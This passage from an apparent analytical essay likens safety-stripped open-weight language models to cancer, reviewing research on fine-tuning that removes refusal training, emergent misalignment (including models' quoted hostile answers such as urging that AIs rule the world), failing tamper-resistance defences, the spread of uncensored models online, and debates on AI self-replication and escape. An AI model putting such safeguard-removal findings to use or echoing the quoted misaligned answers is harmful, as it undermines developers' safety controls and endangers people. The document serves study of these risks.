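Defenders of the mutation account reply that a multi-stage process would produce many partly changed cells. In the worked example above, about 6 percent of cell lines would have the first change by age 60, and very few would have all six. Defenders also point to cases where a specific mutation clearly matters. Children who inherit a damaged copy of *RB1* have a far higher risk of retinoblastoma, and drugs that block the protein made by the Philadelphia chromosome usually control the leukaemia it causes. These cases are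 hard to explain if mutations are a by-product.

This reply is weaker against DeGregori than against Sonnenschein and Soto, because he accepts that cancers need mutations and disputes what limits their spread. The skin data can't settle that dispute, because sunlight both mutates cells and damages the tissue around them, and either effect could explain why mutant clones do well there. The data do show that a driver can give a clone an advantage over its neighbours for decades without producing a tumour, so counting drivers alone will overstate the danger.

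### Removing safety training in one change

Chat models learn most of what they know before developers train them to refuse harmful requests. A safety-stripped model is a derivative from which someone has deliberately removed that refusal. A fine-tuning run that does this consists of many small updates to the weights, called steps. But other people normally receive only the finished result, so the whole run counts as a single change when considering inheritance, and the number of steps measures how much work that change took.

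Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on a handful of examples, for a trivial sum of money, could undo a leading model's safety training. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusal by accident. Models have improved a great deal since then, but this weakness has persisted. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had been specially hardened. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that has lost its abilities is less useful to a criminal.

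All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. Among unhardened models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, reached 0.86 and 0.93 after training on a few dozen examples, so greater size did not help. These are worst cases, because the team tried dozens of settings for each pairing of model and attack, but anyone trying to remove a model's safety training needs only one setting that works. The experiments did not cover the largest open models.

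*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a likely explanation from Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely removes a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" that changes when the model uses them. A model trained to refuse a question may still have the abilities needed to answer it, and a little more training can make it answer again.

In Armitage and Doll's formula, a stripped model is close to the case of k = 1. Suppose 50,000 people hold a copy of Alder, the invented model from earlier sections, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of stripping it. Five stripped versions would then appear every year, starting with the first, for as long as those numbers held. There would be no long latent period like the one before most cancers. The formula doesn't predict how many people would use each version.

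Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training by accident. Hossain and colleagues confirmed that harmless fine-tuning still raises the harmfulness score, though by less than a deliberate attack. The firm that made Alder-Clinic could lose some of Alder's safety training this way without noticing. Alder-Clinic would not be a safety-stripped model under the definition used here, because nobody meant to remove anything, but its descendants would still inherit the weakness.

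### Why a narrow change can have wide effects

A mutation in one gene usually has limited effects, but a few genes control several processes at once. Losing p53, for example, makes cells more likely to divide and less likely to undergo apoptosis. Fine-tuning can similarly affect many parts of a model's behaviour. In the best-known case, emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects.

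Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, discovered by accident that training on flawed code can lead a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data mentioned the flaws. When the team asked the model about other things, it said that AIs should rule the world, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

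Such answers made up 20 percent of responses to a small set of selected questions and 5.9 percent on a larger set. The lower figure better reflects the model's general behaviour, because the team picked the small set after seeing which questions produced interesting answers. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Researchers at Imperial College London later trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and reported rates of up to 40 percent.

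Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusal. Betley's model refused a request for a napalm recipe but gave hostile answers to innocent questions. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing gave far fewer hostile answers to those questions. Removing a model's safety training therefore does not necessarily make it malicious.

Part of the explanation for the spread is that the same weights produce code, advice and conversation. If a model has a general internal tendency towards harmful output, strengthening that tendency may fit the training data more easily than learning a separate rule about code. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI researchers found evidence for something similar and concluded that models pick up various personas in their original training and that fine-tuning can amplify a bad one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the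 internal activity of models before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shift on the training questions overlapped moderately to strongly with the shift on unrelated test questions. A shared tendency would produce this overlap, but the overlap doesn't prove that the tendency caused the answers.

Later replications suggest the effect is real but much less general than first reported. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, so they could subtract the damage that any fine-tuning does. Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both of two training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one run.

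The misalignment also tended to appear late. One of DeepSeek's models had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any measurable misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have prevented this while keeping at least 90 percent of the task. Broad misalignment thus seems to need more training than the narrow task does, at least for code. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the test with medical data, early stopping worked in two-thirds of cases.

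Other studies raise doubts about how much of the effect comes from the content of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost instantly, but most of the improvement came from a difference in answer length and largely disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths. *Position* (2026), which argues for stronger evidence in this field, reports misalignment after training on data with no malicious content. Training on aesthetic preferences produced a misalignment rate of 5.88 percent, and training on scatological ones produced 4.52 percent, close to the rates other researchers had obtained with deliberately bad data. Either unusual but harmless training can cause emergent misalignment, or the usual scoring method mistakes some odd answers for hostile ones. Both possibilities weaken the original explanation that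 a model generalises from secretly harmful code to harm in general.

### Attempts to make removal harder

If one short fine-tuning run can remove a model's safety training, a developer might try to make removal take more steps. Tamper-resistant training attempts this after a model has learned its skills, for example by simulating attacks during safety training and teaching the model to withstand them. Inventors of these methods have often claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of the field which found that the best defences of the same kinds held for only several hundred steps when outside researchers attacked them.

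Their own tests were also discouraging. They rebuilt seven defences, and under full-strength attack most left the harmfulness score within 0.04 of an undefended model's. A defence called TAR did somewhat better on one Llama model, lowering the average score from 0.85 to 0.79. In an earlier hardened version of that model, published by TAR's inventors, the protection had reduced the score on the knowledge test to about 0.18, against 0.45 for the ordinary model. Some defences did help against a much weaker attack. Booster, for instance, cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could be useful against accidental damage, but they won't stop someone willing to train for longer.

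O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the unwanted knowledge out from the start. They removed documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The stricter of their two filters discarded about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. Further training for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text did not fully restore the missing knowledge. That was more than ten times as much training as earlier defences had withstood.

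Ten thousand steps is still not much retraining, since it took less than a day on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create. Their models were small, and multiple-choice questions are a rough measure of dangerous knowledge. Filtering also has two weaknesses that screening the documents more carefully would not fix. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. Filtering is also a poor way to protect refusal, because it seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

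Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested two of these models, one filtered and one unfiltered, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They first rewrote some of the filtered model's weights to change how it responded to further training without changing its answers. After a short retraining run, the filtered model got 69.3 percent of the training questions right, about the same as the unfiltered one. Without the rewriting, it got 58.5 percent. A different rewriting made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

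In the retest by Rosati and colleagues, the rewritten filtered model scored 54 percent on questions outside the training set and the unfiltered one scored 60 percent, so a little over half of the original gap had closed. These results don't quite support the paper's conclusion, stated at one point, that the original resistance was simply an artefact of how the weights were written down. Each model had only three runs, all far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original test. But the retest does show that slow recovery under one attack doesn't guarantee slow recovery under another.

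Newer methods also intervene during the original training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to steer unwanted knowledge into particular parameters, which the developer then deletes. Restoring the knowledge took as many steps as it did after strict filtering. *DETER* (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and reports that actively suppressing it during training made it substantially slower to restore than filtering did. These results are provisional, given how earlier claims fared once outsiders tested them.

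None of these methods protects a model quite as a body protects itself. A cell that escapes one control on growth usually still faces others, such as apoptosis, shortening telomeres and the immune system. If two independent barriers each fail once in a thousand cases, both fail only once in a million. Tamper-resistant training makes the one necessary change harder to make, which lowers p in Armitage and Doll's formula but leaves k at 1. Even a second barrier would add less protection than the formula suggests, because a person who has deliberately got past the first will usually try to get past the second too.

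Filtering is more like depriving a tumour of blood, because the model lacks something it needs and the protection lasts until someone supplies it. The closest these experiments came to layered protection was combining filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. Circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous text in a prompt, which filtering can't do, while filtering held up much better under retraining. But when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models and also gave them the relevant text, every combination failed.

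A body also has barriers to cancer outside the cell, as the tissue-centred biologists rightly stress. A hosted AI service has some equivalents, since the company can screen requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty version. None of these safeguards apply when someone downloads the weights and runs them on a private computer.

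## How safety-stripped models spread and why removal rarely ends them

A safety-stripped model can stay on its maker's laptop or reach thousands of other people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that open-weight models can spread "irreversibly on the web". Whether a particular model spreads this way depends on how many people copy it and how quickly anyone deletes the copies.

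### From maker to repackager to application

Suppose somebody strips Alder and uploads the result to Hugging Face. The full file is too large for many home computers, so a second person, who has never had contact with the first, uploads a compressed version from another account. A third person builds a chatbot on the compressed version and publishes the code. If Hugging Face then deletes the first upload, the compressed version and the chatbot still work.

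*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, traces this path for real models. The company searched Hugging Face for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies (about 2.4 for each original), and 547 merges.

Makers and repackagers are mostly different people. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original. Of these, 61 percent had published only one, and 24 percent had also published compressed copies. Repackaging is far more concentrated. At least 1,011 accounts had published compressed copies, but three of them produced 52 percent of the total. Those three may not be fully independent, because the owner of the third says he is part of the first one's team.

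Repackagers also differ in how they choose models. One of the three largest accounts chose models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". Another converts models of every kind, and stripped ones make up only 6 percent of its output. Some take requests from users. As a result, some originals are copied far more than others. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies from one maker's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each, while the remaining originals averaged about two.

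Businesses use the same channels as hobbyists. A company that sells access to AI models paid a well-known maker to produce a safety-stripped model, and volunteers then repackaged it 73 times.

10a Labs searched GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a stripped model. General chatbots made up 37 percent, and cybersecurity tools and document processing 16 percent each. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards, and called the rest ambiguous. The applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) in total, an average of seven each, so most probably have few users.

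### How reliable the counts are

The weakest part of the 10a Labs study is how it sorted pages. 10a Labs gathered 17,727 candidate pages from Hugging Face by searching for keywords and collecting everything from 15 accounts already known to be prolific. GPT-5 then assigned each page to a category in a single pass and rejected 30 percent as irrelevant. 10a Labs acknowledges that nobody checked a sample by hand, so GPT-5's error rate is unknown.

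Even a modest error rate could make the 25 percent figure too high. If the classifier flagged every malicious application but also mislabelled a tenth of the others as malicious, the true number would be about 274 applications, or 17 percent.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) did use human reviewers in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Two security professionals examined 229 GitHub applications built on uncensored models and judged 14 (6 percent) malicious. All 14 offered sexual role-play or storytelling. The two studies defined "malicious" differently and looked at different periods, so this result doesn't refute the earlier figure of 25 percent, but the gap is wide enough to leave that figure unsettled.

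10a Labs collected everything from known prolific accounts, which may make the activity look more concentrated than it is. It also did not search private collections or rival hosting sites, so it must have missed some models.

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face as of July 2025. They mapped which models and datasets came from which others, then trained a program to infer from related models and datasets whether a model lacked safeguards. The program would probably flag a model trained on a collection of harmful answers even if the model's description didn't mention safety, so it can catch models that a keyword search would miss. The team tested 84 of the flagged models and judged all of them uncensored.

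Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, relied on keywords and found 8,608 repositories by September 2025.

| Study | Period | Models counted | Compressed copies | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,182, including merges | 8,164 | Someone deliberately removed the safety training, or repackaged such a model |
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 | The model lacks proper safeguards, whether or not it ever had any |
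| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | 8,608 | About half | The name, tags or description contain words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" |

The totals are less alike than they look. The most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is a base model that its developer released without safeguards, so it isn't safety-stripped. Ten models, most of them general-purpose releases like this one, account for almost half of the list's recorded downloads. 10a Labs therefore has the definition closest to "safety-stripped", though its classifier may not have applied it correctly.

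All three totals also mix originals with copies. Without the compressed copies, Lin and colleagues' figure falls to 2,951, which is a better estimate of how many distinct variants they found. Counts without copies are more useful for estimating how many times people have removed safety training, while counts with copies are more useful for judging how hard the resulting models would be to delete.

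### How often stripped models comply

Sokhansanj also tested whether the modified models behave as labeled, giving 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of them and to five ordinary models. The modified models complied at least partly with 80.0 percent of the prompts, compared with 19.2 percent for the ordinary models. Model size made no consistent difference. The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had given 74.1 and 18.8 percent, and 10a Labs still quotes the 74.1 percent figure.

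GPT-5 graded these answers too, but here Sokhansanj checked its grades against his own for 300 answers. They agreed 99.7 percent of the time on whether the model had complied. The worst of the other AI graders he tried agreed with him only 68 percent of the time, so a classifier that nobody has checked can be unreliable.

However, the 80 percent figure doesn't measure danger. Some of the prompts, such as a request for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, test compliance with Chinese law, and few people elsewhere would consider it unsafe to answer them. The sample also favoured large and recent models. One of the five ordinary models complied with 39 percent of the prompts.

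Lin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing modified models alongside their parents. In one group, makers had edited the weights to suppress refusal, without retraining the model. The parents answered 12.5 percent of harmful prompts, while the edited versions answered 68.0 percent. In a second group, where makers had trained the models on harmful or refusal-free data, the rate rose from 20.6 to 77.6 percent. Each group had only 12 modified models, but the increases are too large for the models to differ from their parents only in how they are labelled.

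### Faster production and easier installation

Stripping a model already cost little money, but until late 2025 it took some knowledge of how models work inside. A free tool then reduced the job to a single command. Makers published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

Automation probably caused most of this rise, though perhaps not all of it. According to 10a Labs, the tool accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026. At 338 a month, that leaves about 155 made in other ways, still well above 89. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, because 38 percent of all originals in the study don't identify the tool their makers used.

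New applications on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase had begun to accelerate by mid-2025, months before the tool existed. 10a Labs links this growth to a catalogue that lets people install a ready-compressed model with one command. The catalogue appears in the instructions of 43 percent of the applications, while 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use the same family of stripped models, largely because the catalogue includes it by default.

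The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing. Applications built on ordinary models may have multiplied just as fast in 2025, and 10a Labs doesn't compare the two growth rates.

Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up 47.5 percent of repositories but only 10.1 percent of downloads. He concluded that most people download the full versions and that the compressed ones are more like infrastructure. This seems to contradict 10a Labs' emphasis on repackagers. However, the account that 10a Labs ranks as the largest repackager had 21.5 percent of all downloads in Sokhansanj's data. Unless most of those were of uncompressed files, 10.1 percent must be too low. Sokhansanj inferred compression from names and tags, and he warns that the labels are often missing.

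### A simple model of supply and removal

The effect of deleting stripped models depends on how fast new ones arrive. Let U(t) be the number publicly available in month t, F the number of new ones each month, and b the share of existing models that are still available a month later, either because nobody removed them or because someone uploaded them again. Then

U(t+1) = bU(t) + F

If b is below 1 and neither number changes, U settles where losses equal arrivals:

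U = F / (1 − b)

With F = 338 and b = 0.5, the steady number is 676. No one has measured b, so its value here is an assumption. If moderators deleted every stripped model at once and then returned to their usual routine, there would be 338 a month later, 507 after two months and 634 after four, or 94 percent of the original number. A one-off purge has little lasting effect unless b or F also falls.

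| | b | F | Steady number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 338 | 676 |
| Halve b | 0.25 | 338 | 451 |
| Halve F | 0.5 | 169 | 338 |
| High persistence | 0.9 | 338 | 3,380 |
| High persistence, halve b | 0.45 | 338 | 615 |
| High persistence, halve F | 0.9 | 169 | 1,690 |

Halving the supply of stripped models always halves their steady number. Halving b reduces that number by less than half if b starts below two-thirds, and by more than half if it starts above. If stripped models are hard to get rid of, b is high, and better removal would help more than slower production, if anyone could achieve it.

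Copying makes a high b more likely. Suppose moderators delete any given upload within a month with probability 0.8. A model with no copies then has a 20 percent chance of remaining available. With two copies, the chance that all three uploads are deleted is 0.8³, or 51 percent, so the model has a 49 percent chance of remaining somewhere. With nine copies, as for the prolific maker described above, that chance is 89 percent. This calculation treats deletions as independent, but closing one account can remove many copies at once. Repackaging is concentrated in a few accounts, so the models are easier to remove than these numbers suggest.

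Mathematicians call the random version of this model a branching process with immigration. In an ordinary branching process, each individual leaves a random number of successors, and if the average is below one, the population is certain to die out. C. R. Heathcote's *A Branching Process Allowing Immigration* (1965) added newcomers in each generation, and Athreya and Ney's textbook *Branching Processes* (1972) covers the theory. With a steady flow of newcomers, the population usually ends up fluctuating around F / (1 − b), even though every line still dies out. If the 676 models survived or disappeared independently and new ones arrived at random, the total would typically fluctuate by about 26 in either direction.

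Actual removals are less regular. After 10a Labs had collected its data, one of the three largest repackaging accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 stripped copies it had published. 10a Labs states that further copies of these still exist elsewhere but did not count them, although a count would have measured b directly.

The nearest thing to such a measurement involves image models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that a site for sharing image generators changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. Users re-uploaded some of them to Hugging Face, and the 5,000 in the headline is about a tenth of the number deleted. Others may have reappeared on sites that nobody searched, but most of the deleted models did not return to the one large site where a reporter looked, so removal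 can reduce availability a great deal without ending it.

The formula also leaves out differences in popularity. People are more likely to save and re-upload a widely used model, so b is probably higher for the models that matter most. Halving F would mostly prevent obscure models and might barely affect applications that depend on one established model family.

### Takedowns and immune surveillance

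Bodies face a similar problem, because mutations keep producing abnormal cells. In the 1950s, Macfarlane Burnet and Lewis Thomas proposed that the immune system finds and kills many of these cells before they form tumours, an idea called immune surveillance. People who take immune-suppressing drugs after an organ transplant have higher rates of several cancers, especially skin cancers and those caused by viruses. Mice without working lymphocytes, the white blood cells that recognise specific targets, also develop more tumours after exposure to a carcinogen.

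Cells display fragments of their own proteins on their surface, and T cells, a type of lymphocyte, can kill cells whose fragments look abnormal. In the model, this killing lowers b but not F, the rate at which new mutants arise, which depends more on DNA repair. Likewise, a takedown removes a model that somebody has already stripped, while tamper-resistant training tries to prevent the stripping.

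Hugging Face instead relies heavily on its users for detection. Reporting a repository opens a public discussion, according to the site's *Moderation* page. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists possible responses to a high-risk model, including making it less visible, asking its owner to restrict access and disabling access.

Lin and colleagues report that Hugging Face had identified and flagged only 16.52 percent of the uncensored models they found. This probably overstates what the platform did. The flag is a tag reading "Not For All Audiences", and according to the newsletter anyone can propose it, but the model's authors have to accept it. Visitors can click past the warning. The percentage therefore measures how many models carry a warning label, and is weak evidence of how many the moderators reviewed or removed.

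Testing every model would be more thorough but would take a lot of machine time. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing one model takes at least ten minutes, and Hugging Face had about 700,000 language models in mid-2024. Installing them all would take one machine more than 13 years, or a hundred machines seven weeks. Checking only models with many downloads would be far quicker.

The immune system can also remember a target and respond faster the next time. The simplest counterpart is for a site to keep fingerprints of banned files and check new uploads against them. This would stop an exact re-upload but not a compressed version of the same model. A behavioural test could recognise the compressed version, because it still answers requests that the original safety-trained model refused.

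Tumours sometimes escape immune attack by no longer displaying the protein fragments that T cells recognise. Stripped models could escape removal in a similar way. They are easy to find now because most makers advertise the stripping. If a platform began deleting every model with "uncensored" in its name, makers would have a reason to choose other names, and the remaining models would be harder to find. There are already small signs of concealment. Lin and colleagues describe a role-play service with over 14,000 active users that renamed the stripped models it ran to hide where they came from.

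The largest difference is that immune cells travel through most of the body, whereas a platform can delete only what is on its own servers. Lin and colleagues found that 33 percent of the uncensored models were also available on at least one of five other hosting sites. Nobody can take back the copies that people have already saved to their own computers.

Some tumours nevertheless stay small for years while the immune system holds them in check, and a platform might similarly aim to keep stripped models scarce. 10a Labs suggests that intervening against the few large repackagers would affect the most copies. But other people could take over their work, since much of it is automated.

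### Legitimate uses

A platform that deleted every stripped model would also remove some that people use for good reasons, much as an immune system that attacks healthy cells causes disease. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* quotes the head of an AI security company as saying that such models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. A researcher at a US counterterrorism centre adds that police could use them to simulate possible attacks. An ordinary model might refuse these tasks because they resemble crimes.

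In *SomethingAwful at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, Pletenev (2024) suppressed a Llama model's refusals for a use that directly reduces harm, rewriting abusive messages in neutral language. Models with safety training can refuse to handle such text. Human judges preferred the model's rewrites to human-written ones in several languages.

Other users object to refusals. Some complain that chatbots turn down harmless requests, and many want sexual fiction or role-play between adults. The developer of an automated stripping tool told NPR that AI models are tools, like search engines, and that a few companies shouldn't decide what everyone may ask. He also argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful forever.

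His argument gives a reason for some people outside large companies to have such models, but it doesn't show that unrestricted public access is the best way to provide them. Security researchers, for example, could apply for access to them, although somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and he opposes that kind of control.

Nobody knows how much of the use is for good or bad purposes, because the models run privately. The models' descriptions are a rough guide to the uses their makers expect. Lin and colleagues found sexual role-play in the descriptions of 3,446 models (30 percent) and offensive cybersecurity in 413 (4 percent). The largest group, 44 percent, was advertised as offering uncensored content in general. Neither research nor crime appears to be the main attraction, though a rare use can still do serious damage. NPR cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have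 used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack on a building.

### Applying the four-part test

Stripped models meet the first condition because they descend from a parent model, and the second because later copies inherit the missing refusals. Lin and colleagues tested 12 compressed models, which answered 68.1 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 71.9 percent for the versions they were made from. Merging can dilute the trait. In one case, parents that answered 85 and 47 percent of the prompts produced a merge that answered 58 percent. But the result isn't always in between. The most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test was a merge that complied more often than one of its parents.

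The third condition, that the change itself increases copying or persistence, is harder to establish. The repackager who selected models by words such as "uncensored" evidently copied them because of the change. For those models the condition holds if copying by people counts as reproduction, which depends on whether human choice can act as natural selection. But an account that converts everything would have copied an ordinary fine-tune just as readily. Total downloads don't establish the condition either. All the repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million of a single ordinary Qwen model. A proper test would compare the number of copies of similar derivatives with and without their safety training removed.

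The fourth condition requires the variant to harm a larger system that it belongs to and draws on. The general public is a poor candidate for that system. A stripped model can help someone hurt other people, but so can a weapon, and neither belongs to society in the way a cell belongs to a body. Hugging Face is a better candidate because it stores and distributes the files. But the models would meet the condition only if they damaged the site, and the upload and download counts don't show that they do.

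The community that shares open models is another possibility. Its members benefit when developers release weights, but some makers of commercial applications ignore the licence terms. Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 98 uncensored open models behind such applications had licences that forbid commercial use. Ignoring the terms resembles cheating, and it would do serious damage if it led developers to stop releasing their models, though for now that reaction is conjecture.

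A stripped model on a private laptop fails the fourth condition more clearly. It may be closer to HeLa, a line of cells from a woman's cervical tumour that laboratories have grown since 1951. She died that year, but the cells still multiply because researchers feed them, divide them and send them to one another.

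## Whether human choice among models amounts to natural selection

A tumour clone grows because its cells divide more often, or die less often, than the cells around them. Model files do not divide or die, but some variants become common because people download them, copy them and build products on them. The third condition of the four-part test is that a change increases a variant's copying or persistence, so whether model variants meet it depends largely on whether copying by people should count.

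Evolution by selection requires variants that pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of copies. These conditions can be met whoever does the copying, and Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders choosing their animals and plants. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* requires more for computers to evolve into humans' successors: they must learn to replicate completely without human intervention. Selection in general can't require this, because viruses evolve by selection even though they rely on the machinery of the cells they infect to copy them. But an infected cell can't compare viruses and pick one, whereas people can inspect a model, decline to copy it and change their minds later.

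### Two variants competing for users

Suppose two derivatives of Alder compete for the same users. Let x be the first one's share of all the copies in use, and let a and b be the monthly growth factors of the first and second, meaning the number of copies next month for each copy now. The replicator rule gives the first one's share a month later:

x′ = a × x / (a × x + b × (1 − x))

The odds, x / (1 − x), are therefore multiplied by a / b every month. This is the rule given earlier for mutant and normal cells, with adoption in place of cell division.

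If adopters favour one of two variants by a factor of 1.2 a month and it starts with 1 percent of the copies, its odds start at 1 to 99 and are multiplied by 1.2 each month. It reaches half the population after t months, when 1.2^t = 99, which takes about 25 months. Another 25 months would bring it to 99 percent. This rule describes only shares, so a favoured variant can also take over a shrinking population.

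This calculation assumes that every user might switch. Suppose instead that the first variant is a stripped version of Alder, and that only a tenth of users would ever want one. Its 1 percent of all users is then a tenth of its possible market. If the same factor of 1.2 applies within that market, the variant has half of it after 12 months, which is 5 percent of all users. Its share of all users can never pass 10 percent.

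| Months | Share if anyone might switch | Share if only a tenth might |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 12 | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| 25 | 49.1% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 98.9% | 10.0% |

The two columns barely differ for the first six months, so fast early growth is a poor guide to how common a variant will become. A model file can't raise the limit on its own spread by creating demand, the way a tumour can by attracting new blood vessels, although the people who publish the file can advertise it.

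### Breeding or wild evolution

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. According to the philosopher Boudry's summary in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Hendrycks argued that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection and will favour AIs over people. Boudry and Simon Friederich had already replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), which compared AI development to the domestication of animals. They argued that selection should produce the opposite of selfishness because companies, regulators and customers all press for helpful and obedient systems. They accepted that selfish AI could evolve if systems went feral, reproducing in the wild without human supervision.

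Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Their paper, *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, separates "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. One of its ecosystem examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there without anyone selecting for them, though Tierra was a closed experiment.

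Both sides therefore agree that controlled breeding differs from wild evolution, but they disagree about which of the two describes AI. Open-weight derivatives are one of the main cases in dispute. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and his co-authors argue that models in open-weight communities are easy to copy and modify, and that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants succeed. To them this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds without any central programme, often without thinking of themselves as breeders. Their aims varied and so did the results, so he expects a single selfish type of AI to be less likely when many people do the selecting.

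Boudry's description partly fits the people who repackage stripped models. The account that looked for "uncensored" models was breeding for a trait. An account that converts every model is not choosing traits, and neither is a programmer who accepts a catalogue's default. Boudry can count these as unconscious breeding, but the more he includes in that category, the less reassuring it is. Breeders who wanted flat-faced bulldogs also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. His point about variety is stronger, since the makers of stripped models advertise them for purposes as different as role-play and hacking.

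Another disagreement is about whether selecting for intelligence makes AI harder to control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that farmers bred animals for traits that left human control intact, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape. Boudry replies that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. Chess is a weak test because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with internet access can do many other things.

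Open-weight derivatives raise a different problem for the domestication argument, which is whose control matters. Removing a model's refusals makes it more obedient to the person running it but removes a restraint its developer added. Selection for docility can thus favour a model that helps with malware as well as one that books appointments. Boudry accepts that people with bad aims will breed harmful systems. He compares them to tobacco companies, whose cigarettes do harm because the companies pursue profit, not because the cigarettes have evolved to be selfish. That seems right as an explanation of where stripped models come from, but it also means that a domesticated model may be dangerous to people other than its owner.

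Boudry made his case in a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, which called the original paper's assessment of how close the danger is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July with *Reply to Boudry*, which argues that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because evaluators can test only a complex system's behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. A simple calculation supports this. If a model fails disastrously once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of catching it. A hobbyist who publishes a derivative model will usually run far fewer test conversations.

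They also cite experiments in which language models copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that the abilities open the way to uncontrolled evolution. For now, the spread of derivatives on public sites fits Boudry's account better, because people upload, convert and install them. The experiments weaken his case about the future, because the domestication argument depends on people controlling which systems reproduce.

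Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. This leaves open most of the policy question, which is whether a given measure is cost-effective. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the original paper recommended that AI reproduction stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". No developer has such control over an open-weight model once strangers have downloaded it, so the recommendation amounts to a case against releasing the weights of any model that might evolve. Judging whether that is cost-effective would have to include the lost benefits of open release.

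### Thresholds for evolvable AI

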